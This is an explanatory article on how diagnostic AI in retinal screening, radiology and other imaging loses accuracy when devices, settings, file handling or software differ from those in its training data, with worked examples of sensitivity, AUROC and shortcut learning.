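# How medical AI fails when its input comes from poorly calibrated or low-quality devices

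## What stands between the patient and the AI's answer?

Diagnostic AI tools take a recording of a patient and return a finding. The recording can be a chest X-ray, a photograph of the retina, a heart tracing or a single number such as an oxygen reading. Most of these tools use machine learning, in which developers collect many recordings with known diagnoses and train a mathematical model until its output matches those diagnoses as closely as possible. By March 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices that met its requirements for sale, according to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025), a review of how such systems get worse in use.

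A model works from a file, not from direct contact with the patient. The file depends on the device that made it, the device's settings and software, and the person who operated it. If any of these changes, the file changes, and the model's answer can change even though the patient's body is the same. The obvious cause is a worn or badly adjusted device, but an excellent new one can have the same effect if it differs from the devices that supplied the training data.

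The clinical pipeline is every step from preparing the patient to acting on the AI's output, including the device, operator, file transfer, software and reader. Screening for diabetic retinopathy involves all of these. The disease damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Health services regularly photograph the retinas of people with diabetes to check for the disease, and software can grade the photographs.

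### From the eye to the file

Clinics differ in how they prepare the pupil for the photograph. The camera lights and photographs the retina through the pupil, and a small pupil lets too little light through. In England staff widen the pupils with drops and take two 45-degree photographs of each eye. In Scotland they take one photograph without drops and widen the pupils only if that photograph is unusable (Scanlon, Gruszka-Goh and colleagues, 2024, *The Scanning CONfoCal Ophthalmoscopy foR DIAbetic eye screening (CONCORDIA) study paper 1*). In *Artificial intelligence in diabetic retinopathy screening*, a study at an eye clinic in Ancona, patients rested for a few minutes in a dark room instead of receiving drops.

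The patient then rests chin and forehead on a support while the operator aims the camera, which determines the part of the retina in the image. Under its image-quality guidance, updated in March 2026, England's NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme accepts a picture of the macula, the area of sharpest vision, only if the centre of the macula is more than two disc diameters from the edge of the image (the disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye) and the fine vessels within the macula are visible. If a picture falls short, the operator should reposition the patient, try the camera's small-pupil setting or photograph around whatever is clouding the view. Operators' skill and patience in doing this vary from clinic to clinic.

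Optics and sensors also vary. *Handheld Fundus Camera for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a table-top camera that records 3744 × 3744 pixels over 45 degrees and needs a pupil of at least 4 mm, and a handheld one that records 2368 × 1776 pixels over 50 degrees and needs at least 3.1 mm. Both differ from the Optos California that Scanlon and colleagues used, which scans about 135 degrees of the retina with red and green laser light. The International Agency for the Prevention of Blindness (IAPB, 2021) specifies a minimum field of 45 by 35 degrees and at least 30 pixels per degree, which still allows cameras to vary widely. In its guidance on camera approval (updated in May 2025), the NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme lists 21 entries for cameras that English services can buy and 20 for older ones that they can no longer buy new but may keep using if the pictures remain acceptable.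 Two clinics with the same model can still get different pictures, because the programme leaves servicing and cleaning to the local provider.

Before saving a picture, software inside the camera adjusts the brightness and colour balance of the sensor's output, and may also sharpen edges or raise contrast. The handheld camera just described, for instance, automatically adapts its exposure to each eye. Manufacturers use different rules for these adjustments, and a software update can change the rules even when a clinic keeps the same camera.

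The image must then reach the AI in a form it can use. Radiology departments mostly store images in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), an open standard that keeps each image together with details of the patient and device. Eye care has been slow to adopt it. *Ocular Imaging Challenges, Current State, and a Path to Interoperability* (Goetz, Boland and colleagues, 2024) describes manufacturers that keep images in proprietary databases, and devices that release only a summary report unless the clinic pays for another licence. *Recommendations for Standardization of Images in Ophthalmology* (Lee, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), written for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, noted that moving image data between two manufacturers' equipment required a custom-built interface. Compression is also common, according to *Development and Implementation of an Ambulatory Orders-Based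 Ophthalmology Imaging Workflow* (Oswald, Presley and colleagues, 2025), so one clinic may send the full image and another a smaller copy with less detail. An AI vendor may accept either. RetinaLyze's customer page, *Input data and device compatibility*, lists both DICOM and JPEG, a format that usually discards detail to save space. RetinaLyze also marks some cameras there as "not verified" and asks clinics to use each camera the same way every time.

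### From the file to the decision

Most image models accept only a fixed number of pixels, so software shrinks the photograph first. In an example based on figures from NHS Scotland's training handbook, *Diabetic Eye Screening Services in Scotland* (2003), a photograph 1,024 pixels wide covers 8.6 mm of retina, so each pixel covers a square 8.4 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) wide. Shrinking the photograph to 512 pixels wide makes each pixel cover about 17 micrometres. At 224 pixels, each covers about 38 micrometres, and a pixel containing a lesion narrower than that also includes surrounding tissue.

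In *Mobile-Ready Automated Triage of Diabetic Retinopathy Using Digital Fundus Images* (2026), software crops the dark margin, subtracts a heavily blurred copy of the picture to even out the lighting, raises the contrast and shrinks the result to 512 × 512 pixels. *Balanced Few-Shot Episodic Learning for Accurate Retinal Disease Diagnosis* (2025) shrinks pictures to 224 × 224 and acknowledges that fine detail can disappear. How much detail survives also depends on the field of view of the picture the clinic sends. A blood vessel in a 135-degree picture shrunk to 512 pixels is roughly a third as wide, in pixels, as it would be in a 45-degree picture shrunk to the same size.

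Many systems then apply a quality gate, a check that accepts or rejects an input before it reaches the diagnostic model. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes a protocol in which the gate's result determines the operator's next step. The operator takes two 45-degree pictures of each eye with a specified camera and submits them. If the software finds the quality insufficient, the operator tries again, up to three attempts in total. If all three fail, the patient gets dilating drops, and the operator waits until both pupils reach 5 mm or 30 minutes have passed, then has three more attempts. If those also fail, the final result is "insufficient quality".

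Other workflows do not screen out poor images. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, every picture went to the algorithm, and neither the algorithm nor the human grader could label a picture "ungradable", the usual term for an image too poor to support a diagnosis. England's rules for human graders fall in between. Under NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme guidance, an inadequate picture still leads to referral if it shows serious enough signs of disease, but counts as ungradable if it shows no signs, or only mild or stable ones. This distinction makes sense because a blurred photograph can reveal disease but cannot rule it out.

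The model computes a score, often between 0 and 1, from each accepted picture, and two clinics may run different versions of the model. The tool reports a finding when the score is above the decision threshold, which clinics or vendors can set higher or lower. Finally, people act on the result. The smartphone tool in *Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI* sorts patients into urgent referral, suggested referral and yearly follow-up. In Scotland, according to *The contribution of the English NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme*, automated analysis takes normal retinal pictures out of the queue for human graders. A wrong "normal" has worse consequences there than in a clinic where a specialist looks at every picture.

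### Counting the errors

Suppose that 1,000 people attend screening and 100 of them have retinopathy that needs referral. The figures are invented.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Score above the threshold | 90 | 90 |
| Score below the threshold | 10 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the tool flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Lowering the threshold catches some of the ten missed patients but also sends more healthy people to hospital unnecessarily.

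AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate diseased from healthy patients, without using a threshold. The 100 diseased and 900 healthy patients form 90,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. AUROC is the share of those pairs in which the diseased patient has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

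The AUROC can hide a failure that matters to patients. If a darker camera lowers every score by the same amount, the order of the patients stays the same, and so does the AUROC. But the threshold does not move, so perhaps 20 more diseased patients now fall below it, along with 60 healthy patients who used to trigger false alarms. Sensitivity drops to 70%, and specificity rises to about 97%.

### Different cameras, different patients

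Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it meets in use. Acquisition shift is the part of it that comes from how the data were recorded, as opposed to who the patients are. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, make the separation precise by treating an image as an imperfect measurement of the body. Let Y be the disease, Z the true anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and X the image. When the disease shapes the anatomy and the camera records it, the probability of any combination of the three is

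P(Y) × P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z).

The first factor is how common the disease is, and a change in it is called prevalence shift. The second is how the disease appears in the body, which can also vary between groups of patients. The third is how the eye is captured in an image, and this is the only factor that changes in an acquisition shift. *RadEdit* (2023) lists what can change it in practice: the scanner's maker, hardware and software, the imaging protocol, the patient's position, and markings on the image. Differences in patients' age, sex or ancestry are classed separately, as population shift. If the "diagnosis" in the data is a grader's reading of the image, two sites can also disagree because they grade by different rules.

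Even with the same camera, a change in prevalence can change the share of flagged patients who have the disease. In the table, half of the 180 flagged patients have it. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, and sensitivity and specificity stayed at 90%, the tool would flag 260 people, of whom 180, or 69%, would have it.

Clinics seldom differ from a model's training setting in only one respect. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution research scanner, then used in ordinary hospitals with weaker scanners and younger patients. If its accuracy drops there, the drop alone doesn't show whether the scanners, the patients or both are responsible. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) stresses that the cause matters for choosing a fix, because methods that correct for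 acquisition shift fail when the change is in prevalence.

Acquisition shift can arise even when the device stays the same. *Dataset from fundus images for the study of diabetic retinopathy* describes 757 photographs that staff took with a single camera model, discarding pictures that were out of focus or clouded by cataract. A model trained on such a collection would not process a poor photograph until it was used in the clinic, and Castro and colleagues count this kind of filtering as a source of acquisition shift. Shift can also build up at one site over time as equipment, practice or patients change, which is called drift.

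### Two meanings of "calibration"

To calibrate a device, a technician compares its readings with a known standard, such as a certified weight for a scale or a printed colour chart for a camera, and adjusts the device until they match.

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often patients have the disease. For example, about 80% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.8 should turn out to have it. Guan and colleagues use the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis may give risks that are too low in a hospital where 20% do, even if it still ranks the patients correctly and every instrument there works properly. Conversely, if a camera's lamp fades, a vendor may be able to adjust the model's probabilities to fit the local patients again, but this won't correct the dim pictures.

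### Three kinds of bad input

A recording can be accurate but still look unfamiliar. In *A comparison between a white LED confocal imaging system*, Sarao, Veritti and colleagues (2019) photographed the same eyes on the same day with an LED camera and a conventional flash camera, and the flash pictures were distinctly redder. (One of the team worked for the maker of the LED camera.) Doctors use both types, but software may not work equally well with both. In *Clinical and technical evidence*, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) raises this concern about EyeArt, a program that grades retinal images. If EyeArt's reference points come from standard 45-degree photographs, it might grade the LED camera's pictures differently.

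Other recordings have lost information. Flash photographs are prone to poor contrast, uneven light and over- or under-exposure, as *Optical coherence tomography angiography* notes, though an experienced photographer can avoid many of these faults. A small pupil, a cataract, heavy compression and shrinking the image too much do similar damage. Software can brighten such a picture, but it cannot recover a lesion that left no trace in the pixels. The distinction between recordings that have lost information and those that are merely unfamiliar is not always clear. For example, a very red picture keeps its detail until the red channel reaches its maximum value, after which the detail is lost.

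The last kind is a recording that is wrong but looks normal. At the children's hospital where Oswald and colleagues work, technologists used to type each patient's details into each imaging device by hand. One wrong digit can attach a flawless photograph to another patient's record. Manual entry can also swap the labels for the left and right eyes, which is one reason to want the automatic eye identification in IAPB's specification. Outside imaging, a sensor that always reads a little high gives a plausible but wrong number.

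Any of the three problems can affect a single recording or everything a clinic produces. Guan and colleagues warn that even one unreadable image can lead to a confident wrong prediction, whereas a shift across a whole site tends to reduce performance gradually. A quality gate is most likely to catch lost information, because it can measure blur and darkness in the image. It may well pass a sharp photograph with unfamiliar colours, and it cannot tell from the pixels that a photograph was filed under the wrong name.

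## Why does a different device change the AI's answer?

The brightness of a pixel depends on both the patient and the device. Suppose one camera records healthy retina at a brightness of about 120 and a small haemorrhage at about 80 (the numbers are invented). A model trained on its pictures may learn to treat 80 as a sign of bleeding. If the clinic then buys a camera that makes everything 40 units darker, healthy retina will appear at about 80, and the model may report bleeding in a healthy eye.

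The previous section's chain from disease (Y) through anatomy (Z) to image (X) explains this more generally. A diagnostic model has to work backwards along it, from the image to the probability of disease. By Bayes' rule, that probability is

P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y) / P(X).

Here P(X | Y) is the chance that imaging a patient with diagnosis Y produces image X. It is the sum, over every possible anatomy Z, of P(Z | Y) × P(X | Z).

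The last factor, P(X | Z), describes the device. If it changes, the correct answer for the same pixels can change too, so a model trained on two or three devices learns a rule that holds for those devices. Castro and colleagues point out that if the data a model meets after training can differ from its training data in any way, performance can be arbitrarily poor. Real devices differ in more limited ways, and a uniform change in brightness is fairly easy to correct. Other differences are harder to correct, either because of how models learn or because the device never recorded the necessary information.

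### Traces that people barely see

A neural network can pick up differences between devices that are too faint for a person to notice, because it can add them up over the whole image. If random noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, averaging all 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image shrinks the noise by a factor of 224, the square root of 50,176. If a device made every pixel brighter by one-twentieth of the typical noise in a single pixel, nobody would see the change, but it would shift the average by about 11 times the remaining noise. Networks compute more complicated summaries than an average, but similar arithmetic applies to any pattern that repeats across the image, such as the ripple that sharpening software leaves around edges.

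Even units of the same model leave such traces. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four units of the same photoacoustic scanner model, a device that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. The units differed in sensor noise and in laser energy at each wavelength. One had broken sensors, and in another every eighth sensor responded slightly too early.

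The team then corrected patients' images from these two faulty units by filling in the broken sensors' signals, realigning the early signals, filtering out ring-shaped noise, averaging over time and matching the depth of the tissue. After these corrections, the two sets of images were much more alike, but a network could still identify which unit had made an image, with an AUROC of 1.0. Given only 3 × 3 mm patches, it reached 0.98 using all the wavelengths and 0.74 using one.

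Some traces of the site where a scan was made are coarse enough to remain after the scan is drastically shrunk. In *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, Rahbar (2026) studied brain MRI scans of 546 people from six sites. Rahbar shrank the scans of 331 of them to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and trained a simple classifier to predict the site and the patient's sex. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex.

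Rahbar also tested foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. A classifier could predict the site from the output of one model, pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, with a score of 0.948. The score was 0.956 when random weights replaced the trained ones, so the site information was already in the scans, and pretraining neither created nor removed it. Sites can differ in their patients as well as their scanners, but adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis left the score almost unchanged. Unrecorded differences, such as how much patients moved their heads, could still contribute.

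### When the scanner predicts the disease

The trace a device leaves in its data does little harm unless it is linked to disease in the training data. It often is, because hospitals use different machines for different patients. A model can then improve its accuracy by recognising the machine, which researchers call shortcut learning. The shortcut stops working wherever the link between machine and disease is different.

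The classic demonstration is Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of those from a network in Indiana. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

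The figure of 0.931 was misleading even for the two hospitals that supplied the training data. The model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The combined figure is higher because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without, who can come from different hospitals. In about 73% of pairs in the full datasets, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH. A program that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image would get all of those pairs right. It would also get half credit for the 25% of pairs that come from a single hospital, for an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried this on their test images and got 0.861.

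The model could easily have learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. A separate network trained to do this was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture to show left or right. But the rest of the image also contained clues. In a sample of 100 NIH images, almost three-quarters of the regions in an average image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

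To check whether models used this information, the team trained them on samples of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the model scored 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score for those hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The drop for Indiana is uncertain because that set had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia (the 95% confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap). The widening gap between the two scores is much stronger evidence that the models used this information.

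Hospitals differ in patients, image processing and labelling as well as in scanners, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the device. Within Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital's archive stored with black and white reversed. The team noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards than in the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%).

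Bender and colleagues controlled the link between device and disease more directly. They trained models to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, in images from two units of the same scanner. When the disease was equally common on both units in the training data, accuracy was similar on both. When it was more common on one, the model was more likely to predict disease for images from that unit and less likely to for images from the other, and its AUROC fell when the test data didn't have the same imbalance. When all the training images from one unit came from diseased patients and all those from the other came from healthy ones, the model's answers depended only on which unit had made the image.

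In all of these experiments, the images contained traces of the device, but the model relied on them only when they predicted disease. Rahbar's result therefore does not by itself show that any diagnosis was wrong. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) also distinguishes the information a model encodes from the information it uses. For stronger evidence, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends altering the suspected cue, breaking its link with the disease, or recording the same tissue on different devices.

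Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Stable but Wrong*, created such a link in chest X-rays and then reversed it. They chose training images so that every patient with an enlarged heart was X-rayed from front to back and every healthy patient from back to front. No label or image was wrong, and training looked entirely normal. The model reached 97.9% accuracy on images with the same pattern, but about 40% when the team swapped the views. A model that used only the view would have got nearly all the swapped images wrong, so this one probably also used the heart's appearance to some extent. The perfect link was artificial, and it involved the direction of the X-ray beam rather than the make of the machine.

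### Models that pass the same test and differ on a new camera

A model can also depend on the device without gaining anything from it. Suppose that a model uses two features of a lesion, its shape *a* and its colour *b*, and that on the training cameras the two always have the same value. The model computes

score = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*.

Every value of *w* gives the same scores on the training cameras, so neither the training data nor a test on those cameras can show which value is best. Chance events during training determine which value the clinic's model has. When the clinic later brings in a camera that lowers *b* by 1, the scores fall by 0.1 if *w* is 0.9, but by 0.9 if *w* is 0.1.

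D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training setting. In the pneumonia example, recognising the hospital improved the score on the internal test, whereas here depending on colour doesn't affect the score.

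Researchers trained a model for diabetic retinopathy ten times, changing only the random numbers that set some of its weights at the start of the last stage of training. The model was developed with photographs from the United States and from eye hospitals in India. They tested all ten versions on a standard set of 3,712 images and on 287 images from a type of camera that had not been in the training data. The AUROC varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard set. A smaller test set produces more variation anyway, but the difference remained after the team allowed for this (p = 0.007).

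Two of the ten versions gave probabilities that matched the true rate of disease almost equally well on each of the four familiar camera types. On the new camera type, the relationship between predicted and actual risk clearly differed between the two versions. A developer who tested only on the familiar cameras would have had no reason to prefer either version. The study covered a single model and one unfamiliar camera type, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

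Later work has found similar instability within the training setting. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), small changes in training altered individual patients' predictions even when the models' overall performance was statistically indistinguishable. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that two training runs of the same model can differ enough for one to look like a real improvement. A vendor that retrains its product on the same data could therefore change how it behaves on a particular clinic's camera without changing its test score.

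Foundation models still have this problem. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, compared 15 pretrained models for classifying white blood cells. They kept each model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its output, using images from a single source. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity with the share of positive answers that are correct. All 15 models scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on new images from the same source, but their scores fell by 34% to 72% on three other image collections.

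The original ranking would also have been almost no help to a buyer choosing a model for another scanner. The model ranked first dropped to tenth on one of the other collections. All 15 models scored lowest, between 0.25 and 0.45, on images taken with a smartphone and an Olympus microscope. The models differ in design and training data, so their varying results are not underspecification in D'Amour's strict sense. The collections also differ in staining and preparation, as well as in equipment.

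The buyer could not have spotted the problem from the models' stated confidence either. The average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.4 percentage points on the original source but 35 points on the other collections, mostly because the models were confident about wrong answers. One family of models performed well when the team altered the stain colours artificially but failed on real images from another scanner, so passing a simulated test like this is weak evidence that a model will work with a real device.

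### Two devices, one curable

In the cases so far, the image may still contain the evidence of disease, but the model handles it badly. A device can also fail to record that evidence in the first place.

Suppose a tool's scores for healthy patients follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores for diseased patients follow the same curve centred on 2. The tool flags anyone who scores above 1.645, which includes 5% of healthy patients and 64% of diseased ones. The clinic then replaces its device with one of two others. Device A adds 0.5 to every score. Device B adds random noise, unrelated to the patient, with mean 0 and variance 1.

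| | Original device | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives at the old threshold | 5% | 13% | 12% |
| Sensitivity at the old threshold | 64% | 80% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Sensitivity after resetting specificity to 95% | 64% | 64% | 41% |

Device A shifts both curves by the same amount, as the darker camera in the previous section did, but to the right instead of the left. More patients of both kinds therefore cross the threshold, while the AUROC stays the same. Raising the threshold from 1.645 to 2.145 restores the original results exactly.

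Device B leaves the curves centred on 0 and 2 but makes them wider. It adds a variance of 1 to the original 1, so the standard deviation rises to about 1.41 and the curves overlap more. The difference between a random diseased patient's score and a random healthy patient's has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so its standard deviation is 2. This difference is above zero 84% of the time, which gives the AUROC of 0.84. To get specificity back to 95%, the clinic has to raise the threshold to about 2.33. That is above the average diseased patient's score, so the tool misses most diseased patients. A lower threshold would miss fewer of them but cause more false alarms, and a higher one would do the reverse.

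No software can subtract this noise, because a single score doesn't show how much of it is noise. If a second recording has independent noise, averaging the two scores halves the added variance, and sensitivity at 95% specificity recovers to about 50%.

A clinic might struggle to tell which problem it has. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of them diseased, the tool originally flags about 109 people. It flags about 194 with device A and about 170 with device B, so staff see a sudden rise in referrals in both cases. As Castro and colleagues note, images in routine use don't come with confirmed diagnoses, so the clinic can't simply calculate the AUROC. A device that lowered every score, as the darker camera did, would be even harder to notice, because staff would see fewer false alarms while the tool missed more disease.

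Real devices usually do some of both. In the blood-cell study, the largest effect Sharma and Tapadiva could measure was a shift in the average values of the features the models compute, which resembles the effect of device A. But correcting for that shift, which a later section covers, recovered only part of the lost accuracy. An AI tool's scores also changed after a software upgrade to mammography machines, as the next section describes.

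Detail can also be lost after the X-ray is taken, and a better X-ray machine would not restore it. Zech and colleagues warn that shrinking X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, as they did themselves, removes useful findings. The model can then discard more. In *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026), researchers made small artificial changes to chest X-rays, such as blurring a tiny patch, and checked whether classifiers could detect them. When the classifiers used the single summary that each of five foundation models produces for the whole image, detection was close to chance. When they used the models' output for the affected patch alone, the AUROC was at least 0.99. An ordinary network trained on the full images reached 0.93 to 0.99, so the changes were visible in the pixels but lost in the summary. The study tested these artificial marks, not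 real lesions.

### Dividing a loss between scanner and annotators

When a model does worse at a new hospital, part of the drop in performance may come from differences in how people there decide the "correct" answers, rather than from the device or the patients. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each source contributes in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*.

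The model outlines the brain lesions of multiple sclerosis on MRI scans. The data covered 53 patients from four centres, and seven experts had outlined the lesions. The main measure of accuracy was the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. It is 1 if the outlines match perfectly and 0 if they do not overlap.

Dividing the blame is awkward because the causes can interact. Suppose that a new scanner alone costs 4 points, new annotators alone cost 2, and both together cost 10. If the scanner changes first, it seems responsible for 4 points. If it changes second, it seems responsible for 8, because the loss goes from 2 to 10. The team used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages over all the possible orders. For two causes,

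scanner's share = ½ × (loss from scanner alone) + ½ × (total loss − loss from annotators alone).

In this example the scanner gets 6 points and the annotators 4, which adds up to the full 10.

The formula requires losses that nobody can observe directly, such as the loss with the new scanner but the old annotators. The team estimated these losses by training classifiers to distinguish cases from the old and new settings, then giving more weight to the training cases that most resembled new ones. An earlier paper, *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022), had used Shapley values in this way for simpler tasks. Both methods require researchers to know in advance which causes affect which parts of the data.

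In one experiment, Gordaliza and colleagues trained a model on one expert's outlines and tested it against the other experts' outlines. In another, they trained it on data from three centres and tested it on data from the fourth. The table shows the average share of the loss and its spread.

| What changed | Measure | Scanner's share | Annotators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Dice | 1.6% ± 7.1% | 7.4% ± 8.9% |
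| Annotator | F1 | 5.8% ± 12.3% | 12.8% ± 14.8% |
| Centre | Dice | 6.5% ± 9.1% | 2.6% ± 5.8% |
| Centre | F1 | 14.2% ± 12.9% | 8.4% ± 9.8% |

The method assigns the larger share to the cause that the team deliberately changed, as it should. A hospital with a new scanner would then check the images first, and one whose experts draw lesions differently would check the labels first. But for the Dice score, every spread is larger than its average, so the split in a particular case could be very different. The team also tested only one unfamiliar centre. In the experiment meant to change only the scans, the method still assigned 8.4% of F1 to the annotators. The team attributes such leftover shares to causes that cannot be cleanly separated in real data, and says the method still needs to be checked on artificial data where the true shares are known.

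The reweighting also requires some old scans that look like the new ones. There may be none, since the classifiers in Rahbar's study could tell one site's scans from another's almost every time. Without similar old scans to give more weight to, the estimate of the scanner's share becomes unreliable, and this is most likely when the scanner has changed the most.

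## How much does performance fall when a scanner, its settings or its software changes?

In radiology, the loss ranges from nothing measurable to performance no better than chance. It depends on what changed and on what researchers measured. Some report the AUROC, and others report results at a fixed threshold, which can get much worse while the AUROC stays the same, as with device A in the previous section.

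### From one maker's scanner to another's

In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the same experiment on seven public collections of scans. Four contained CT scans (computed tomography, cross-sections of the body built from X-rays taken at many angles), two contained MRI scans and one contained chest X-rays. The team split each collection by scanner maker, trained a separate network on each part, and tested every network on new patients from both parts. The table shows how much the AUROC changed when a network was tested on the other maker's images instead of images from the maker it was trained on.

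| Task | Change in AUROC (scanner used for training) |
|---|---|
| Prostate MRI: tumour | −0.286 (Siemens), −0.035 (others) |
| Breast MRI: cancer stage | −0.072 (GE), +0.005 (Siemens) |
| Chest X-ray: enlarged heart | −0.018 (maker "3"), −0.116 (maker "5") |
| Kidney CT: tumour | −0.056 (others) |
| Lung CT: malignant nodule | −0.032 (GE), −0.048 (others) |
| Head and neck CT: tumour | −0.018 (GE), −0.015 (others) |
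| Throat cancer CT: papillomavirus | +0.002 (GE), +0.013 (Toshiba) |

Guo and colleagues report a drop in performance in eleven of fourteen settings, although their results list only the thirteen above. The average drop was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. The prostate network trained on Siemens scans did worst, falling from 0.791 to 0.505, almost exactly chance.

A plausible reason that performance falls most on MRI is that operators choose the timing and angle of the radio pulses, which determine which tissues look bright. CT scanners use a fixed brightness scale, with water at 0 and air at −1,000, and Guo and colleagues add that settings such as slice thickness and dose are more standardised in CT. But the ranking is based on few results. The X-ray average comes from a single collection, and without the one prostate result, the MRI average would be 0.034, close to the figure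 for CT.

Part of each change may also arise because one maker's images are harder for any network, not because the scanners differ between training and testing. On prostate images from the other makers, the Siemens network scored 0.505, a drop of 0.286. A network trained on images from those makers scored only 0.692 on them, which is 0.187 higher. The remaining 0.099, about a third of the drop, reflects harder test images.

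The same check removes one apparent exception. The breast network trained on Siemens scans did slightly better on GE images (0.796) than on Siemens images, but a network trained on GE scans scored 0.836 on those GE images. Only the throat cancer task shows no consistent loss in either direction. Many of the smaller differences are well within the variation between repeated training runs, which had a standard deviation as high as 0.14.

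These were small research networks, and differences between scanner makers may partly reflect differences between hospitals and their patients. The prostate scans, for example, came from three Dutch centres. Scans from different hospitals also usually differ in several settings at once. In *Deep learning model for automatic detection of incidental adrenal abnormalities* (2026), the CT scans used for development typically had 5 mm slices and a tube voltage of 100 kV, while the scans for the external test had 1.5 mm slices, 120 kV and a much lower tube current.

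### The same CT scan, processed differently

Researchers can isolate the effect of a single setting by processing each patient's scan in several ways. A CT scanner collects raw X-ray measurements, and its software turns them into images using a filter called a reconstruction kernel. A sharp kernel brings out edges and noise, while a soft one smooths both. In *Artificial intelligence as an independent reader of risk-dominant lung nodules*, Mao, Heuvelmans and colleagues (2025) tested AVIEW LCS, a commercial tool, on scans of 300 people screened for lung cancer in Tianjin, China. Every scan came from the same scanner model, and the tool read each one in four versions. The team included staff from Coreline Soft, which makes the tool.

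The tool had to decide whether each scan contained a nodule that mattered. Nodules are small spots in the lung, mostly harmless but sometimes early cancers, and screening guidelines base follow-up mainly on the most suspicious one. Two radiologists agreed that 111 of the 300 scans had a nodule that mattered. The tool identified 86 of these scans (77.5%) with a medium-soft kernel and 35 (31.5%) with a sharp kernel.

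With the sharp images, the tool still located 82% of the nodules that mattered, against 87% with the medium-soft kernel, a difference that could be due to chance. But it labelled most of them as calcified. Calcium usually marks a harmless nodule, so the tool treated the scan as having nothing to follow up. This error accounts for 58 of the 76 scans it missed. A likely cause is that sharp kernels exaggerate brightness at edges, which can make a small nodule look denser than it is, though the team did not test this.

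The radiologists judged nodule type on medium-soft images, which gives that setting some advantage, but this can hardly explain a fall from 77.5% to 31.5%. Sending the tool the sharp images would also be an easy mistake in practice. The trial's protocol used them to measure nodule volume, so both versions existed for every patient. If a file-transfer rule picked the sharp version, the tool would misread the scan even though its technical quality was excellent.

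### Thick slices and small nodules

Slice thickness made little difference in the Tianjin scans. Going from 1 mm to 2 mm slices with the same kernel lowered sensitivity from 77.5% to 74.8%, a drop that could again be due to chance. Thicker slices should reduce performance more, because each voxel's value is an average across the thickness of the slice.

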